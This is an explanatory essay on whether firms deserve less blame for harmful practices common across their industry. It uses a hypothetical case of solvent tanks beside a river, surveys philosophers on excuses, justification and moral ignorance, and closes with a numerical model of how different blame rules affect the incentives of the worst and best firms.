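# Blame for industry-standard practices and the incentives of the worst performers

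## What it means to blame a firm less for a common practice

Industry custom is what most firms in an industry do, whether or not any rule requires it. When a custom is harmful, a firm that follows it can tell its critics that everyone does it. Accepting that defense may lessen the blame on firms that behaved no worse than their rivals. It may also change how much care firms take later, including the careless ones. The subject therefore raises both the moral question of what firms deserve and the practical question of how blame affects their conduct.

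Suppose eleven firms store solvent in tanks beside the same river. None has fitted an overflow alarm, which costs a few hundred dollars. Ten have a retaining wall around the tanks and a yearly inspection, while the eleventh has neither. Over the years, every firm has a spill that contaminates the wells of some households downstream.

Doing without the alarm is the industry custom here. The eleventh firm is a laggard, meaning a firm that takes clearly less care than most of its industry. The damage to the wells is third-party harm, which falls on people who are not the firm's customers and cannot bargain with it. A customer who dislikes leaking drums can buy elsewhere, but the households cannot put pressure on the firm that way.

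How far a firm falls short depends on the benchmark a critic uses, which can be a fixed requirement, the industry's typical conduct, or the best firm's conduct. Suppose the fixed requirement is an alarm, a wall and an inspection, and that ten firms lack only the alarm while a laggard lacks all three. The ten then fall short of the requirement by one precaution and the laggard by three. Measured against typical conduct, the ten don't fall short and the laggard falls short by two. Measuring against the best firm gives the same result, since no firm has an alarm. But if a newcomer took all three precautions, the ten would fall short of the best firm by one and the laggard by three.

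People tend to judge conduct against what is typical. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, thought it natural to compare a person with "a certain average standard" and to admire whatever rises above it. As a utilitarian, he held that the right act is the one that most promotes general happiness, and he approved of this habit because praise encourages people to do better. He also wanted the standard itself to keep rising. His view does not excuse the average firm, because he used the average to decide whom to praise and still held that a utilitarian must regard knowingly doing less than the best as wrong.

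Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of blame. In *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, Brink and Nelkin (2024) identify its core as an aversive attitude towards someone, based on the belief that this person is blameworthy. Blameworthiness is how much blame an agent deserves, which may differ from how much others have reason to express. Gardner points out in *Why Blame?* that blame is always for something, so "I blame Joe" is incomplete until the speaker says what for. The laggard's managers can therefore point to the other ten firms when asked about the alarm, but not when asked about the wall or the inspection.

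It is also unclear whether anyone can blame a company itself, as opposed to the people in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) lists reflection, deliberation, decision-making and self-determination among the capacities an agent needs to be a proper target of blame. A firm arguably has equivalents of these, since its staff report a risk, a committee weighs the cost of an alarm, and the board votes. It has no feelings, so anyone who thinks the point of blame is to produce remorse will see little point in blaming it. But Gardner counts a dispassionate loss of faith in someone as blame, and people often lose faith in companies. On this understanding, to blame a company is to hold that its decision reflects badly on it as an organisation, and to trust or respect it less. Which individuals deserve blame is a separate question. The company may deserve considerable blame even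 if an engineer who asked for the alarm and was overruled deserves none.

### Four claims inside "everyone does it"

A manager who answers a complaint about the missing alarm with "everyone does it" may be offering a justification, a reason why leaving it out was not wrong in the circumstances. *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991), an article on business ethics, states that a person whose act is morally justified does not merit blame or punishment for it. The fact that other firms also leave out the alarm cannot justify the omission by itself, but it can create a reason that does. For example, the tanker drivers who serve the river may all have learned to watch the gauge, and an alarm at only one site would lead them to stop watching it there.

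Gardner adds a condition that many such defences fail. A good reason justifies an act only if the agent acted for that reason. He imagines an arms dealer or an estate agent who claims to be keeping worse people out of the market. If that is not why they do the work, they have no valid justification. The same is true of a manager who first hears about the drivers and the gauge from the firm's lawyer after the spill.

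Another manager may concede that the omission was wrong but offer an excuse, which is a reason to blame the agent less for a wrong act. Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, observes that we can judge an act wrong without judging the agent to blame for it. Gardner's standard examples are reasonable mistakes of fact and reasonable but powerful emotions such as fear. In both, the agent pays proper attention to the reasons for and against the act and still gets it wrong. Excuses can be partial, so it makes sense to speak of blaming a firm *less*.

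A firm with a justification may continue without the alarm as long as its reason holds, but a firm with only an excuse has done wrong and has every reason to fit the alarm now. Industries that win sympathy for an excuse tend to treat it as permission to keep doing the same thing.

"Everyone does it" can also mean that the firm may deserve blame, but voicing it will achieve nothing because all the firms in the same position will ignore it. Gardner distinguishes blame from reproach, which is blame conveyed to the person blamed. Blame is an attitude, so it should be judged by whether it fits its object, while reproach is an action and can fairly be judged by its results. The futility claim, even where it is true, is therefore a reason to stay silent and does not reduce the blame the firm deserves. Brink and Nelkin likewise hold that a person can be blameworthy even if blaming them would be counterproductive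 or hypocritical.

Hypocrisy matters more than usual when a practice is common. If one of the ten firms criticises another about the alarm, the obvious reply is "who are you to blame me?" Philosophers call a critic's eligibility to blame "standing". On the more usual view, hypocrites lack it, so a common practice disqualifies many potential critics, including those who know the trade best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think even hypocrites have standing. The households downstream keep theirs, as does any of the ten firms that criticises the laggard over its missing wall.

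The last claim is that the firms' shared choice is evidence. Ten firms, each with its own engineers, did without an alarm, so perhaps an alarm is not worth having. How strong this evidence is depends on how the firms decided. Ten separate assessments would be strong evidence, but if nine firms copied the tenth, their agreement is roughly as informative as a single assessment.

If the ten did assess the matter carefully and were still mistaken, Gardner would say that their reasonable mistake excuses them but does not justify what they did. Baron, in *Justifications and excuses*, treats it as an open disagreement whether someone who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief has a justification or only an excuse. *Being Fully Excused* challenges the distinction more broadly, arguing that the textbook excuses of ignorance, duress and compulsion can bear directly on whether an act was permissible.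 The line between justification and excuse is thus contested, and the mistaken industry is a borderline case, but a firm that omits a wall its own engineers asked for is clearly not.

### How the practice became common

The number of firms that do something does not settle which of these claims is sound. The history of the practice does much more.

The practice may have become common because nobody on the river realised that tanks overflow when a pump runs on unattended. *Responsibility and reproach* (1989), an article on wrongs that a society has come to accept, describes how acceptance and the lack of criticism keep wrongdoers from noticing what they are doing. Shared ignorance of this kind is a good basis for an excuse, but it gives little support to the claim about evidence, because firms that never considered an alarm never judged it unnecessary.

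But ignorance is an excuse only when it is innocent. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a lifeguard who performs the wrong kind of resuscitation on an infant, who then dies. She did not know the right procedure because she had slipped out of her training to smoke, aware that she might miss something important. A whole industry can likewise be at fault for its ignorance if it avoids commissioning a study that would have embarrassed it. Even innocent ignorance is an excuse only for a time. After the first spill, the other ten firms can hardly claim that they had no reason to inspect their own tanks.

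Competitive pressure can also make a practice common. In this version of the case, every manager knows about the alarm but fears that a firm that pays for it will lose orders to one that does not. The plea that everyone does it is again usually an excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, coercion and situational pressures may reduce what an agent deserves to the extent that they take away the agent's freedom. In extreme cases the plea becomes a justification. *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* counts the hardship of refusing a widespread practice as unavoidable harm if the only ways to escape it would put whoever refuses out of business.

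Whether competitive pressure excuses a firm depends on the price of the precaution. An alarm that costs a few hundred dollars won't ruin a firm, so one that blames its rivals for its own lack of an alarm is exaggerating. A wall may cost a hundred times as much, and competitive pressure could explain much of a firm's failure to build one, except that ten firms on this river built walls and survived.

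Competitive pressure also weakens the claim that an industry's failure to take a precaution is evidence against it. If managers want an alarm but leave it out for fear that competitors will undercut them, its absence doesn't show that they think it worthless. The same pressure somewhat strengthens the argument that blame is futile, at least when critics target one firm at a time, because a firm that gives in may lose business to one that ignores its critics.

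The remaining possibility is that firms deliberately agreed on the standard. For example, a trade association committee might consider the alarm but write a rule that requires only walls and inspections. If the committee studied past spills and listened to people outside the industry, its decision is evidence that the alarm adds little. The agreement may also help to justify the practice, because drivers and fire crews know what to expect at every site. But firms that took part cannot claim ignorance of a precaution they discussed. Competition is also a weak excuse, since the committee could have required the alarm of every firm without putting any member at a disadvantage. If they left it out to save money, they deserve blame for writing the rule as well as for following it. A firm that joined later and had no vote has a stronger case for leniency.

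Most real customs probably have mixed origins, and firms have an interest in presenting the most flattering one. An outsider has reason to be suspicious when a practice harms third parties. When a bad practice hurts customers, some of them leave, and the firms learn something from the loss. The solvent firms lose no sales when they foul wells, so a practice like theirs can survive for decades without anyone testing whether it is reasonable. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that it is reasonable.

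### Backward-looking and forward-looking blame

Blame can be backward-looking, based on what the agent did and deserves for it, or forward-looking, based on what blaming the agent will cause.

Some philosophers have defended the forward-looking view as a complete account of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* quotes Moritz Schlick, who wrote in 1930 that the question of who is responsible concerns only "the correct point of application of the motive". For Schlick, the responsible person is the one whom reward or punishment would motivate. J. J. C. Smart argued similarly in 1961 that to blame someone is to grade their conduct as bad and to believe they would have refrained if given a motive to do so.

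R. Jay Wallace objects that a forward-looking approach to blame leaves out its central attitude, which is backward-looking and directed at the person who did wrong. The approach also considers how the response might influence other people, so in exceptional cases it could recommend treating someone as blameworthy even though everyone knows they are innocent.

The pleas divide in the same way. Writing about criminal law in *Justification and Excuse*, Ferzan (2011) finds excuses a better fit for retributive theory, which ties punishment to desert, while justifications most naturally address a concern with consequences. An excuse for the missing alarm is a claim about what the ten firms deserve, whereas the claim that reproach would be futile is a prediction about its effects.

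The question about laggards is mostly predictive. Suppose that newspapers, neighbours and officials all stop criticising firms for the missing alarm. The eleventh firm still deserves as much blame as before for having no wall and no inspection, because its conduct hasn't changed. But its next decision might. Its managers may see that a wall and inspections would now free them from criticism, and build the wall. Or they may conclude that the public has stopped caring about tanks, and build nothing. One of the other ten firms may have been thinking of fitting an alarm to quieten its critics, and now has less reason to do so. We can't tell which of these effects is the largest by considering what the firms deserve.

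Asking how blame affects incentives does not commit anyone to Schlick's theory. A person can agree with Wallace that blame is about the wrongdoer's past conduct and still want to know how a public habit of reproach affects everyone who sees it. This wider audience poses a problem for a theory of what blame *is*, but it is the main interest when the question is how firms will behave.

What each firm deserves still matters. Blame should be in proportion to the wrong, so a critic who treats all eleven firms alike has made a mistake, even if the uniform treatment happens to improve their behaviour. On the same principle, it would be wrong to punish one of the ten as an example for an omission it shares with all the others, however well that might work.

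## Moral arguments for and against excusing what everyone does

Philosophers disagree about whether a practice being common excuses the people who follow it, and a few argue that it can even justify what they do. Hobbes thought that people need not act on the laws of nature when nobody else does and obeying would mean "certain ruin". Ronald Green cites Hobbes in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* and tries to specify more exactly when someone may do what everyone else is doing.

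### Green's five conditions

Green begins with conduct that is widespread but undesirable, and looks for the circumstances in which one more person may engage in it. In outline, his five conditions are:

1. Refusing to take part would cause unavoidable harm to the person who refuses.
2. Taking part does not do grave harm to others. Nobody may use violence, for example, to escape a threat that does not endanger their life.
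3. Taking part does not encourage other people to behave badly.
4. Refusing would not discourage other people from the practice.
5. Refusing would cause serious and unavoidable harm to others.

The conditions are prima facie, so other considerations can override them. Harm counts as unavoidable only after the agent has weighed the alternatives reasonably and impartially. Green thinks taking part may even be morally required if refusing would hurt people the agent has responsibilities to, such as colleagues in a firm.

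Green decides whether an act encourages or discourages others by treating it as a public rule, which means supposing that everyone knows how people in this position behave and considering what would follow. This matters most for conduct that people hide. A secret bribe may influence nobody but the people involved, but if everyone knew that companies pay, officials would ask for bribes more often. The philosopher Kurt Baier had argued that the only reason to refrain is to avert bad consequences, so someone who cannot avert them has no reason to make the sacrifice. Green complains that Baier leaves it unclear whether these include the consequences of the conduct becoming public knowledge.

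Green's conditions apply to business cases such as payments to officials abroad. A company can argue that its rivals pay and that it will lose business if it refuses. But the loss is avoidable if the company can sell elsewhere, and paying encourages officials to demand more from everyone. Green opposes paying, and adds that refusing may protect a company from further extortion and from damage to its policies and standing at home.

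Griffiths and Crisp are more permissive. They examine four incidents of attempted bribery and argue that, on a plausible ethical view, a business leader might be right to pay. Green's conditions could also permit paying if refusing did enough harm, though it is hard to imagine a bribe that doesn't encourage anyone.

Companies can easily abuse the claim that refusing would make things worse for other people. Green's example is the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe. Their members often argued that if they did not cooperate, the Germans would take control themselves and the Jewish population would suffer more. He accepts the moral logic of the argument but notes that it usually turned out to be factually wrong.

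He also does not accept this claim on its own. In an example by Bernard Williams, a murderer offers to spare twenty people if someone else will kill one. Although saving twenty lives seems a strong reason to agree, Green points out that agreeing invites others to use people as agents of violence in the same way. Green discusses the sale of infant formula in poor countries as well. A company in that business might claim that a less careful rival would take its place, but it would need evidence about that rival and would still have to consider what its own sales methods encourage.

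The firms with the solvent tanks would struggle to meet Green's conditions. Even a firm that could not afford a wall would be protecting itself by putting its neighbours' wells at risk. The condition about discouraging others also makes a justification easier to find in a large, scattered industry, even though the total damage there may be greater. If one of ten thousand scattered workshops fits an alarm, probably nobody notices, whereas if one of eleven firms on a river does so, the others notice and may follow.

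Richard De George responded in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991) that people do not usually accept "everybody's doing it" as a justification for an otherwise immoral act. Children try it on their parents without success. Abraham asked God to spare Sodom for the sake of ten just men, and did not suggest that anyone was just for doing what all the rest did. Green can accept much of this, since in his account the danger of ruin, or of harm to others, is what justifies the act.

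### Reproaching people who are not to blame

Green's conditions suit people who see that a practice is bad and feel trapped in it, while Cheshire Calhoun is concerned with people who see nothing wrong. In *Responsibility and reproach* she discusses the oppressive treatment of women where society accepts it, such as referring to women by unprofessional labels. According to Question Journal's *Should we blame wrongdoers who are merely conforming to widespread social practices?* (2019), she calls this an abnormal moral context, because only a minority has realised that the practice is wrong. In a normal moral context everyone knows the rule, so a thief, for example, can't claim that people have only recently discovered that theft is wrong.

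Calhoun concludes that individuals who take part in an abnormal context are not blameworthy. Her reasons are that people have a limited ability to criticise their own morals and that most of these individuals have heard no criticism from anyone else. Yet she thinks it can be reasonable to reproach them.

If a critic excuses a man's sexist remark because everyone talks about women that way, the next man can offer the same excuse, and nobody learns that the habit is wrong. Excuses don't do this harm in a normal moral context, where most people know the standard. People who hear a thief excused, for example, still know that theft is wrong. But when most people don't know the standard, they are likely to take an excuse for approval. They may also conclude that the practice can't be changed, since nobody seems to expect anyone to resist it. Reproach teaches them the standard and gives them a motive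 to meet it. It also treats them as moral agents who can rise above their social conditioning.

Even when people deserve blame, the futility of reproaching them can be a reason not to do it. Calhoun's argument gives a reason to reproach people who don't deserve blame. If a firm's managers had no way of knowing better, the firm may not deserve blame, but it may still be right for a newspaper to campaign against it.

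Miranda Fricker's *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014) sets a stricter rule for critics. She thinks blame is appropriate only if it was reasonable to expect the person to act differently, to grasp the relevant facts and to understand the moral significance of the conduct. It is inappropriate, in her view, to blame people for missing what their culture had not yet given them the means to see. By this standard, Calhoun's critic accuses people of a fault they don't have. The critic could avoid this by condemning the practice and demanding that it stop, without claiming that the people who followed it should have known better. That would be more accurate but also milder, and some of the force of reproach may come from the accusation.

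Question Journal raises the opposite concern, that Calhoun may be too lenient. Some people do work out for themselves that an accepted practice is wrong, and those who benefit from a practice have an interest in not examining it. Calhoun answers that people in oppressive societies mostly just lack a motive to reflect on their conduct, which she distinguishes from being motivated not to examine it.

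Her answer is more convincing about ordinary people's manners than about companies. A firm that stores solvents employs people to think about what might go wrong, and it saves money if they don't find anything. Its failure to notice a hazard is therefore more likely to have a motive than a passer-by's thoughtless remark is.

### Whether honest ignorance excuses

Calhoun assumes that people who do not know a practice is wrong are not to blame for following it. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have defended a general version of this idea, that moral ignorance excuses people in the same way as factual ignorance. A person who puts white powder in a guest's tea, reasonably believing it is sugar, is not to blame if it turns out to be poison. On their view, a grandfather who beat his children in the equally blameless belief that this was permissible would not be to blame either.

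Some of their opponents reply that moral ignorance is rarely blameless. Rudy-Hiller (2019) discusses two of them in *Moral ignorance and the social nature of responsible agency*. Michele Moody-Adams suspects that people typically choose not to know uncomfortable moral truths. Elizabeth Harman holds that anyone who knows the relevant facts has enough evidence to reach the right moral conclusion.

Arpaly, in *On Being “Blameless Among One’s Contemporaries”*, agrees that moral ignorance does not excuse but rejects this reason. She calls ignorance honest if it does not result from culpable conduct, self-deception or some other motivated irrationality, and she thinks honest moral ignorance exists. For example, almost everyone in many places once believed that masturbation was gravely wrong. Kant shared this belief, which led to cruelty to children. Most people had no evident motive for holding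 it. They had learned it from others and never heard anyone question it, which is also how people form most of their beliefs about medicine.

Arpaly's argument that even honest moral ignorance is no excuse depends on the example of Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in but finds that he cannot. On Arpaly's reading, he cannot because he has come to recognise that Jim is a person like himself. He does the right thing for the reason that makes it right, although he thinks it is wrong. Arpaly takes as a premise that Huck deserves esteem for this.

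She then argues that factual ignorance removes esteem as well as blame. Someone who buys a trinket without knowing that the seller will pass the money to terrorists is not to blame for helping them. If the seller secretly gives the money to a good charity instead, the buyer deserves no esteem for that. If moral ignorance worked the same way, Huck would deserve no esteem, because he doesn't know that he is doing right. But he does deserve it, so moral ignorance must work differently, and people who do wrong while honestly believing it to be right can still be to blame.

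Zimmerman avoids the conclusion by holding that Huck is blameworthy, which is hard to accept. A better reply is that blame and esteem need not follow the same rule. Blame burdens people, so it seems unfair to blame someone who had no reasonable chance of acting better. Esteem does not burden Huck, so fairness is no reason to withhold it.

Rudy-Hiller bases his position on fairness. He thinks that theories like Arpaly's, which look only at how much a person cares about the right things, confuse being bad with being blameworthy. In his view, a person deserves blame only if they also had a fair opportunity to avoid the wrong. He compares blaming people without such an opportunity to strict liability in law, which imposes sanctions on people who could not reasonably have avoided the offence. Blaming them is unfair even if the moral truth might conceivably have occurred to them, just as a threat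 may excuse someone who could have refused.

This dispute has limited importance for many industrial harms, because the firm was ignorant of a fact. Arpaly accepts that an honest mistake of fact excuses a person's conduct if the mistake really explains the conduct and the conduct would have been acceptable had the belief been true. If the solvent firms honestly believed the riverbank was watertight, they have an excuse.

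Her requirement of honesty still rules out a lot. She describes a man who said he did not believe catcalls upset women, because no study had shown it. Another man asked him whether anyone needed a study to show that men dislike being punched in the face. The catcaller did not need research, because he would already have noticed the evidence if he had cared about women's wellbeing. A manager who says that no study proves solvent harms well water may be in the same position. Arpaly also describes "cover beliefs", which people cite to hide their real motives and replace when someone refutes them. If a firm's objection to a precaution turns out to be false and the firm immediately finds another, that is one sign of a cover belief.

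### Comparing people with a replacement

Ignorance may not explain why people go easy on common wrongs. Arpaly gives the example of Vera, a vegan who believes that everyone ought to be vegan. Vera has many friends who eat meat, and she considers some of them great people. She thinks most of them know they should give up meat but are unwilling to lose their favourite foods. Yet she doesn't treat them as she would treat thieves or people who commit assault. She has practical reasons to be pleasant, since she would otherwise have few friends and might convert fewer people. But those reasons would only explain why she hid her anger, and she mostly feels none.

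Arpaly's first suggested explanation is that people often judge one another by their value over a replacement moral agent, an idea she borrows from baseball. Baseball statisticians measure how many more games a team wins with a given player than with a "replacement player", one of the many available players who would work for minimal pay. People make a similar comparison when they reject praise by saying that anyone would have done the same, or resist criticism by saying that they are as good as the next person. A meat eater can compare very well with the replacement even if eating meat is wrong, because the replacement eats meat too.

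The same comparison helps explain why threats excuse. Someone who commits a crime to save their own life may know what they are doing and that it is wrong. Arpaly thinks people excuse them because hardly anyone cares enough about morality to choose death instead. In a group of people who would readily die for what is right, the same act would count as cowardice. For business, this suggests asking how many decent managers would accept bankruptcy rather than do wrong. Perhaps few would, but many would accept a slightly lower profit.

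The comparison makes each person's blameworthiness depend on how other people behave. Arpaly raises this problem herself when she asks whether a homophobe would really be less to blame in a world with more homophobes. Similarly, suppose another fifty companies with no alarms moved to the river. Each existing tank would be as dangerous to the wells as before, and an alarm would cost the same, so it is hard to see why the ten solvent firms would be less to blame.

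Even if the comparison is legitimate, someone has to choose the comparison group. In baseball, the replacement plays in a second-tier team and anyone can look up his results, but Arpaly has no equivalent for morals. She imagines a father who does more of the tedious work of raising children than other fathers do, but much less than his wife. He compares well with the average father but poorly with the average parent, and the result might change again if he were compared with other fathers in his own country. A solvent firm can likewise choose between its neighbours on the river, solvent firms in general and every business that stores something poisonous. If breweries fit alarms to their tanks, solvent firms will prefer a comparison group that excludes breweries.

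Arpaly suggests making sense of such relative judgments through John Broome's argument that nothing is strictly good or bad, only better or worse than something else. Calling people good might then resemble calling them tall. A man can be short for a basketball player without being short for an accountant, and neither description is the true one. On a similar view of blame, the more ill will or indifference people's conduct shows compared with a replacement's, the more blameworthy they are. Arpaly sketches this view without defending it in detail.

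Her other explanation is that we find it hard to get angry about things we expect. Anger involves displeasure, which depends on what a person is used to. A woman who normally sleeps in expensive beds finds the mattress at an airport inn uncomfortable, while another, who has slept for years in a bed too small for her, enjoys it. Vera has similarly got used to people eating meat. A film about cruelty to animals might make her angry with her friends, but the anger would probably not last. Because blame usually goes with a disposition to anger, she may mistake her lack of anger for a judgment that her friends are not very blameworthy.

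Arpaly leaves open whether blameworthiness is comparative or people merely stop being angry about common wrongs. If blameworthiness is comparative, people are right to excuse common wrongs. If people have merely stopped being angry, a common wrong may be as blameworthy as a rare one. Laboratory experiments can measure how lenient people are, but they cannot settle whether wrongdoers deserve that leniency.

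There is some reason to distrust a lack of anger at companies. People get used to a slow leak that has gone on for thirty years but are shocked by a sudden one, even if the slow leak has done more damage. A careless firm also attracts more anger in an otherwise careful industry than in one where nobody expects better.

Arpaly also mentions another source of leniency, which concerns the wrongdoer rather than the critic. In an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, people who saw smoke coming into a room were likely to do nothing when those around them did nothing. She thinks this pull towards doing what others do probably belongs in a full account of when "everyone did it" excuses someone, wholly or partly, but she leaves that account to others.

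### Shared norms and other people's expectations

Blame may also depend on what people can reasonably expect one another to know. Van Schoelandt (2018), in *Moral Accountability and Social Norms*, argues that resentment is fitting only where people can reasonably expect both sides to recognise the demand and its justification. They usually can't expect this when a demand rests on someone's independent moral reasoning, because reasonable people reach different conclusions. Social norms can make such recognition reasonable to expect by giving people a shared understanding of what they may demand of one another.

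One might object that a murderer deserves resentment whether or not he recognises any norm. Van Schoelandt replies that when we resent murderers, we assume they know, or reasonably should know, that murder is forbidden. He thinks resentment is less fitting when they might not, as in cases of severe mental illness or intense indoctrination.

Van Schoelandt's view creates difficulties while a norm is changing. He gives the example of a philosopher whose article mentioned a transgender woman's former name in parentheses. An open letter called on the journal to retract the article, partly because it included the name. The norm against using such names was very new, and Van Schoelandt finds it highly plausible that the philosopher, whose work supported transgender people, did not know exactly what the norm required.

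How much Van Schoelandt's argument helps an industry depends on how specific the norm has to be. The ten firms on the river presumably recognised a norm against letting poison into their neighbours' wells, and fitting an overflow alarm is one way to comply with it. They could say that nobody could fairly resent them for lacking an alarm, because there was no norm about alarms on the river, but they cannot escape a norm they share with the households by pointing to a narrower custom of their own. The argument is more helpful when the kind of harm is itself unfamiliar.

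Rudy-Hiller describes how a whole society can overlook such a harm. Before anyone had coined the term "sexual harassment", men in authority made unwelcome advances to women at work and thought of it as flirting. The relevant facts were easy to see, including that women said no, but neither the men nor the women had a concept that let them fully understand those facts as a serious wrong. Creating one took a collective effort. Rudy-Hiller concludes that people learn much of their ability to notice and respond to moral reasons from their surroundings, as they learn other skills.

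Rudy-Hiller supports this with research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on the "culture of honour" in the American South. In one set of experiments, an assistant bumped into male students in a hallway and insulted them. Southern students reacted more angrily than Northern students, behaved more aggressively afterwards and had higher levels of cortisol and testosterone. The experiments suggest that upbringing affects how people see an insult, but they do not show how far it reduces anyone's opportunity to see that violence is wrong. Rudy-Hiller has to establish that by argument.

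Rudy-Hiller thinks people deserve more blame when they had a fairer chance of recognising the wrong. A British slaveholder had a fairer chance in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, because a powerful movement was by then campaigning for abolition. He would also ask how easily someone could have encountered criticism of the practice and whether the law obscured the wrong. Answering these questions takes history and sociology as well as philosophy. For an industry, the evidence might include complaints from neighbours, warnings from its own engineers and the rules that apply to similar businesses.

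Other people can also expand the range of reasons someone is able to respond to. Holroyd's *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility* compares two theories. Manuel Vargas holds that responsibility depends on an agent's circumstances, so a person whose surroundings block their moral sensitivity may not be a responsible agent in that situation. Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit hold that people can respond to reasons indirectly, by anticipating the judgments of an audience whose opinion matters to them. They compare this capacity to an immune system, which can defend against familiar diseases and also become sensitive to new ones. Holroyd defends a version of McGeer and Pettit's theory.

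She notes that an actual audience may be uncritical. A manager who talks only to other solvent firms will hear nothing about alarms. If the relevant audience also includes people the manager could imagine facing, such as a household with a contaminated well, belonging to a complacent industry is a weaker excuse than it is on Vargas's theory. In practice, the firms have a critical audience once households start to complain.

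### Whether blame changes conduct

Holroyd explains that Vargas and McGeer justify the practice of blame on the grounds that it makes people more sensitive to moral considerations. They do not require every act of blame to have this effect. Rudy-Hiller is inclined to use this idea to decide how good an opportunity must be to count as fair. On this view, a person has enough opportunity if treating people in that situation as open to blame develops moral sensitivity at least as well as the alternatives. Whether someone deserves blame would then depend partly on the effects of blaming people in that situation.

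Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to how blame works. He doubts that a critic's reasons are always enough to make someone change. Much of the time, people change only if they feel the blame is justified. If it seems excessive or unfair, they often become resentful and do the opposite of what the critic wanted. A firm that a newspaper singles out for a practice common to its whole industry is likely to feel this way. The laggard has less reason to complain when the newspaper criticises it for having no wall.

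Tsai arranges the people who receive blame along a scale. Some care a great deal about the moral consideration at stake, some care somewhat, and some hardly care but mind what people think of them. Those at the far end care about neither. If firms vary in the same way, some will act once they hear that their tanks endanger the wells, and others will act because they want to be respected. A firm at the far end will ignore its critics and change only in response to something other than blame, such as a fine or a lost contract.

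Fricker is more hopeful about what blame can achieve. She argues that blame's basic purpose is to make the wrongdoer feel remorse, which she understands as a painful perception of the wrong done. The wrongdoer then comes to share more of the critic's moral understanding. Building on Williams, she adds that blame can give people a motive they lacked by treating them as though they already had it. Tsai develops the same idea. A critic who addresses a manager as someone who naturally cares about the neighbours may help make the manager care.

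He is uneasy about this when the two sides start far apart. The critic then changes a person's conduct by appealing to the wish for esteem or the fear of losing it, and he thinks blame that works this way begins to resemble manipulation or coercion. This worry seems less serious for a company than for an individual, particularly when third parties are in danger. People generally accept that a company may act safely only because it fears for its reputation.

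Fricker regards blame between two people as the basic case and blame directed at institutions as derived from it. Any remorse in a company has to come from its people, and those who feel it may have no control over the budget. She also warns that blame can do damage. A parent who calls an older child hateful for briefly resenting a younger sibling may make the resentment last. In some situations, she says, there may be no point in communicating blame, and even Vera may do more good through patience.

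These philosophers argue mainly from everyday experience of blame between individuals. They identify ways blame could succeed or fail but do not measure how often it does either, and their arguments cannot show how a company will react.

### When a firm knows about the harm

Suppose that after the first spill, every firm on the river receives a report showing that overflowing tanks contaminate the wells and that an alarm would prevent this.

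An honest mistake of fact is a complete excuse, but it cannot last long after the report. Arpaly describes Solomon, who grows up in a remote farming community where he can never discuss science or philosophy with a woman. He may honestly believe that women are worse at abstract thought. If he moves to a modern university and meets female professors and students, the same belief will eventually become prejudice. A firm that has tested nothing and still claims to be unconvinced a year after the report is in much the same position.

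Calhoun's argument would also excuse the firms completely if they shared a society's failure to see that the practice was wrong. Knowing about a harm does not always correct such a failure. Rudy-Hiller points out that people can know all the facts about factory farming without seeing it as the mistreatment of beings that matter morally. But nobody needs a new moral concept to see what is wrong with contaminating a family's drinking water, so Calhoun's excuse fails for harms of that kind once the facts are known.

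Green's justification does not depend on ignorance, so it can apply even to a firm with full knowledge. A firm that cannot refuse without being ruined, and that meets his other conditions, is not to blame at all. An alarm costs too little to put any firm in that position.

Competitive pressure that does not threaten a firm with ruin is at most a partial excuse, and so is the psychological pull of seeing everyone else do the same. Limited opportunity to recognise the wrong is usually a partial excuse too, and it weakens with every warning the firm receives. The comparison with a replacement does not weaken with warnings, since Vera's friends also know what they are doing, but it reduces what the ten firms deserve only if blameworthiness is comparative. If people have simply stopped being angry about missing alarms, that does not excuse the ten firms.

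## A worked model of how blame rules affect the worst and best firms

How strongly blame pushes a firm to improve depends on how much the firm can reduce that blame by taking more care. A small model shows that this reduction varies greatly with the rule critics use to assign blame.

In this hypothetical example, five firms store solvent beside a river. Their levels of care are 8, 5, 5, 5 and 2, where one unit might be an alarm, a wall or an extra inspection. Protecting the nearby wells takes a level of 10, so even the best firm falls short. The firm at 2 is the laggard. Critics can see how much care each firm takes, and they give a firm one point of blame for each unit below 10 unless a rule changes the count.

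| Rule critics use | Blame for the firm at 8 | Blame for each firm at 5 | Blame for the firm at 2 | Blame saved by one more unit of care (firms at 8 / 5 / 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard of 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Industry median | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Half blame for the shortfall most firms share | 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 1 |
| Equal shares of the total blame | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.2 |
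| Fixed standard, with a cap of 4 points | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Average of the other firms, with credit for exceeding it | −3.75 | 0 | 3.75 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

Most firms lack units 6 to 10, so under the half-blame rule each of those that a firm lacks counts for half a point. The laggard also lacks units 3 to 5, which every other firm has, and it gets full blame for them. Under equal shares, the five firms divide a total of 25 points, and each extra unit of care takes one point off the total but only 0.2 off the share of the firm that paid for it. In the last row, the laggard's rivals average 5.75, 3.75 above its own level. The best firm is 3.75 above its rivals' average, and the minus sign on its figure means credit.

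### What a discount for common practice changes

In the model, the plea that everyone does it hardly affects the worst firms' incentives, though critics often worry that it lets those firms off. The laggard carries less blame under the median rule than under the fixed standard, but each added unit of care still reduces its blame by a full point until its care reaches 5, when no blame remains.

The other four firms lose their reason to improve. Suppose that a point of blame costs a firm $10,000 a year in lost contracts and harder recruitment, that a unit of care costs $6,000 a year, and that firms take care only to avoid blame. Under the fixed standard, every firm climbs to 10. Under the median rule, the laggard climbs to 5 and the three middle firms stay where they are. The best firm can drop from 8 to 5 without being blamed, saving $18,000 a year. The industry's average care is 5 before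 and after, but households near the laggard are safer and those near the best firm are in more danger. Some American states have changed whom malpractice courts compare doctors with, which makes it possible to test predictions of this kind.

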